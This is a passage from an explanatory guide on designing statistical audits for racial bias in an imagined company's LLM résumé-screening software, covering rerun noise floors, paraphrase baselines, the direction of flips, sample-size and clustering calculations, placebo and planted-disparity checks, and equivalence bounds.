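The paraphrase should change about as much text as the swap does. In another of their tests, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%. Rewriting a whole résumé would therefore set the floor too high for a name swap, which changes only a few words.

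Rerunning the identical prompt gives an even simpler baseline. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented medical cases through a clinical AI agent ten times each. On average, two runs of the same case gave different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was lowest for sending a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Auditors therefore can't assume that a noise floor measured for one model or type of decision applies to another.

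Auditors also can't assume that temperature 0 removes the noise. It did for three of four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but a model from an online provider still gave different decisions in 22 of 960 comparisons.

#### Comparing like with like

Young and Matthews compared reruns with changes of name, and their results show how easily this comparison can go wrong. They usually gave both patients in a pair the same seed, a number that controls the model's random choices. This can make a comparison more precise, but reruns need different seeds. Here is how often Ministral 3 14B changed its decision about strong opioids:

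| What changed | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Seed only | 16.0% |
| Name only | 8.6% |
| Name and seed | 18.9% |

The last row is the fair comparison with a rerun, and it is slightly higher. Comparing the first two rows could give the false impression that changing the patient's name makes the model more consistent. In the researchers' larger experiment, with 50 published pain cases, changing both the patient's identity and the seed altered answers more often than changing the seed alone, but the median difference was only half a percentage point and the largest was 4.2 points.

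A model may react to any change of wording, so a difference larger than the noise from reruns isn't enough to show bias. Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of edit to patient descriptions, including swapping gender and adding expressive language. Of 24 comparisons, 14 exceeded the noise from reruns, but only two of those also exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. Larkfield's auditor should therefore measure both the noise from reruns and the effect of paraphrasing.

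### Flips in both directions

Here are the auditor's imaginary Stage One results for the 400 applications:

| Difference between version A and version B | Decisions that changed | Passed only in A | Passed only in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a rerun) | 16 (4%) | 8 | 8 | 0 points |
| Two words replaced with synonyms | 20 (5%) | 11 | 9 | 0.5 points |
| One White name replaced with another | 20 (5%) | 9 | 11 | −0.5 points |
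| White name replaced with a Black name | 24 (6%) | 16 | 8 | 2 points |

The first three kinds of change helped and hurt about equally often, but the Black names lost 16 passes and gained 8, which is the pattern the auditor is looking for. A report that gave only the flip rates would suggest that race hardly matters, because the four rates are similar. The evidence of a racial difference is still weak, since 24 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 16 to 8 about 15% of the time.

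A medical example shows why the direction of a change matters. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added details such as race or insurance status to emergency cases. One model changed its urgency rating in 16.02% of comparisons, and a version trained specifically for triage did so in 5.27%. The researchers counted changes towards less urgent care separately, because making a sick patient wait is a different mistake from treating a healthy one too soon. However, they compared cases with an added detail to cases without one, so some of the changes may come from adding any text at all.

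#### Why flip rates miss small gaps

Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out exactly how little a real preference adds to a flip rate. Suppose that an application passes with probability *p* under Emily's name and *q* under Lakisha's, and that the two answers are independent. They differ if Emily passes and Lakisha fails, or the reverse, so the expected flip rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

Two runs under Emily's name differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs under Lakisha's with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The expected flip rate equals the average of these two noise floors plus the square of the gap:

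[*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

If Emily passes 55% of the time and Lakisha 45%, each name's noise floor is 49.5%. The ten-point gap adds only 0.1², or one percentage point, for a flip rate of 50.5%. Few audits could distinguish 50.5% from 49.5%, but many could detect the ten-point gap. A flip rate close to the noise floor is therefore no evidence of fairness. The auditor should test whether flips go one way more often than the other, for example with McNemar's test for paired yes-or-no answers.

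This also limits what a paraphrase baseline can show. Yang and colleagues reran the 70 scenarios from Tamkin and colleagues' audit on two Llama models. Some raw effects were large, up to one unit of log odds in favour of Black people, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons significantly exceeded the effect of a paraphrase. That result is a good reason not to attribute the whole raw effect to race, but it doesn't show that the models treated everyone equally. A preference that always favours the same group can matter even if paraphrases change individual answers more. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that some paraphrases may alter the meaning, which would set the baseline too high.

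In their own test of direction, they asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But making the person a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This rarely changed the answer because, for most biographies, the model gave one occupation a much higher probability than the other.

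### How many applications?

Stage One found a possible two-point gap, and the auditor now needs enough applications to test it. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the gap is real. Young and Matthews give the smallest average difference that *n* pairs can detect with this power as

2.80 × *s* / √*n*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power.

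At Larkfield, each pair scores +1 if only the White name passes, −1 if only the Black name passes, and 0 otherwise. If 6% of pairs disagree and the average is 0.02, the variance is 0.06 − 0.02², or 0.0596. Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2.80² × 0.0596 / 0.02² ≈ 1,170 pairs

That is 2,340 answers. Now suppose that the auditor used different applications for the two groups. Near a 50% pass rate, each answer has a variance of about 0.25, and the variances of the two groups add up:

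*n* = 2.80² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.02² ≈ 9,800 applications per group

The unpaired audit needs 19,600 answers, more than eight times as many as the paired audit. Pairing helps because strong applications usually pass under both names and weak ones fail under both, so differences in quality cancel out.

The saving depends on the noise floor. If 20% of pairs disagreed, the auditor would need about 3,900 pairs. A pilot gives only a rough estimate of the disagreement rate. With 24 disagreements in 400 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 9%, so the auditor might need from about 780 to 1,760 pairs.

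#### Applications for the same job

These calculations assume the applications are independent, but those for the same job may be more alike. Suppose the auditor takes 20 applications from each job advertisement, and the gap between names varies slightly from job to job, so differences within a job have a correlation of 0.02. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.02 = 1.38, which raises the number of pairs needed from 1,170 to about 1,610.

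Clustering can increase the required sample size more in an unpaired audit than in a paired one. Some jobs are much easier to qualify for than others, so the pass decisions themselves might have a correlation of 0.10 within a job. If the two groups' applications came from different jobs, the design effect would be 2.9, and the auditor would need about 28,400 applications per group.

Rerunning a few applications many times doesn't solve the problem. Young and Matthews's first study had only six cases. Treating the case as the unit of analysis, they calculated that even if all six differences pointed the same way, the p-value could not fall below 2/64, or 0.031. However many times they ran each case, that result would not be significant after correcting for the comparisons of seven patient identities with the White man.

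The auditor can save money by concentrating on borderline applications. Suppose that 30% of applicants score between 55 and 85, and that all the disagreements occur among them. Within this range, 20% of pairs disagree and the gap is 6.7 percentage points, so about 345 pairs would be enough before allowing for clustering. Multiplying that gap by 0.30 gives the gap of two percentage points for all applicants. The auditor should still test some applications outside the range, in case disagreements occur there too.

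### Checking that the audit works

Before relying on the audit, the auditor should run it on cases where the right answer is known.

A placebo comparison tests for a gap where none should exist. In Stage One, replacing one White name with another produced a gap of −0.5 points, well within the range expected by chance. The auditor can repeat the analysis many times, each time dividing the White names at random into two groups. About 5% of these comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. If 12% are, the analysis overstates the precision of the results, perhaps because it ignores clustering.

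A planted disparity is a gap that the auditor creates on purpose to check that the audit finds it. The auditor could program a test copy of the software to reject an extra 2% of all applications with names on a particular list, then check that the audit reports a gap of about two percentage points. It's better to plant the gap in the software than in the spreadsheet of results, because this also tests whether the code that inserts new names worked. If that code had failed, a gap planted in the spreadsheet would still appear.

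*The Audit Decides the Verdict* planted four disparities in its triage rankings:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The audit could reliably detect the two larger disparities but not the two smaller ones, which are closer in size to the effects Lukk reported.

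An auditor needs more than a statistically insignificant result to conclude that any gap is negligible. The usual tool is an equivalence bound, a limit chosen in advance below which a gap is too small to matter. A common test requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap to lie within that limit. For ratings of Black job applicants, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used Lukk's published effect of 0.090 points as the limit and could rule out a difference of more than 0.084 points.

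The choice of limit can decide the conclusion. Young and Matthews chose one point on the ten-point pain scale, and every difference was within it. They acknowledged that this limit was generous and also tried stricter ones. On the 50 published cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point. But their study of six cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids.

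Ruling out a gap can take more data than finding one. If Larkfield's true gap were zero and 6% of pairs still disagreed, the auditor would need about 1,290 pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is under two points, and about 5,140 to show that it is under one point, before allowing for clustering.

### Stage Two

The auditor now repeats the important comparison on a copy of Larkfield's live system, after checking that the copy reproduces the live decisions. To allow for clustering and the uncertainty in the pilot, the auditor uses 2,000 new applications, 20 from each of 100 jobs. Imagine these results:

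| Comparison | Passed only in A | Passed only in B | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White name (A) and Black name (B) | 80 | 42 | 1.9 points | 0.6 to 3.2 |
| Two White names | 52 | 48 | 0.2 points | −1.0 to 1.4 |

The intervals account for the design effect of 1.38. The results support the claim that Larkfield's software passes the same application less often under a Black name, though the gap could be well below two points or above three. About 19 fewer of every 1,000 applications would pass under a Black name than under a White one. Repeating the analysis with each name and each job left out in turn would show whether one of them is responsible for most of the gap.

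### Realism, control and cost

*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* observes that auditing methods in practice put experimental control ahead of ecological validity, and critics could object that a more realistic audit is harder to control. Realism and control conflict less for Larkfield's auditor than for a jury researcher, who can't assign a race to a real defendant. The auditor can put both names on the same real application, so every other detail stays the same however messy the application is.

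Adding several realistic details at once does make it harder to explain a gap, but testing every detail separately would be wasteful. Auditors, like jury researchers, have no theory to predict which details matter, so they have to choose using evidence from earlier audits and what they know about the software:

| Detail | What Larkfield's auditor does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, instructions, temperature and cut-off | Copies them | They are cheap to copy and can change the results |
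| Limit on the number of interviews | Tests with and without it | Larkfield adds a limit for some jobs, and such a rule restored a racial gap in Karvonen and Marks's audit |
| Reasoning before the answer | Tests it on and off | Larkfield plans to switch it on, and studies disagree about its effect |
| Length of the job advertisement | Leaves it as it is | There is little evidence that length alone changes the gap |
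| Layout of the résumé | Leaves it out | Larkfield's software sends the model plain text |
| Real consequences for applicants | Leaves them out | They cannot affect the answer unless the prompt reveals them |

If the two names get different answers on 6% of applications, both with and without a limit on interviews, and the disagreements in one condition are unrelated to those in the other, the auditor needs about 2,340 applications to detect a two-percentage-point change in the gap between the names. Each application needs four answers, one for each name with and without the limit, for a total of about 9,400.

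The auditor can test the effect of reasoning in the same audit without collecting more answers. Combining the two settings gives four versions of the software, so each application needs eight answers. But every answer helps to estimate both the effect of the limit and the effect of reasoning, so about 1,170 applications are enough, again with about 9,400 answers. This works only if the two effects are roughly independent. Detecting whether reasoning changes the effect of the limit would take a much larger audit.

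The model's answers may be the cheapest part of the audit. Young and Matthews paid $14.68 for 37,440 short answers from online providers. Full résumés and a more expensive model would raise that cost, but Larkfield would probably still spend much more on building the copy, protecting applicants' data and paying the auditor. That is a good reason to use Stage One to find design mistakes before anyone builds the copy.

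### The minimum design for each claim

| Claim | Minimum design |
|---|---|
| The model can respond differently to Black and White names | Paired applications, several names per group, a placebo comparison and a test of direction |
| Larkfield's software passes fewer applications under Black names | The same tests on a copy of the deployed system, with a random sample of real applications and the real cut-off |
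| Any gap at Larkfield is under two points | The same design, a two-point limit set in advance, a planted gap that the audit recovers, and a 90% interval within the limit |
| Limiting interviews changes the gap | The same applications under both names, with and without the limit, and about twice as many pairs as for the gap alone |
| Names affect who gets an interview | A test of the whole process, including the recruiters |
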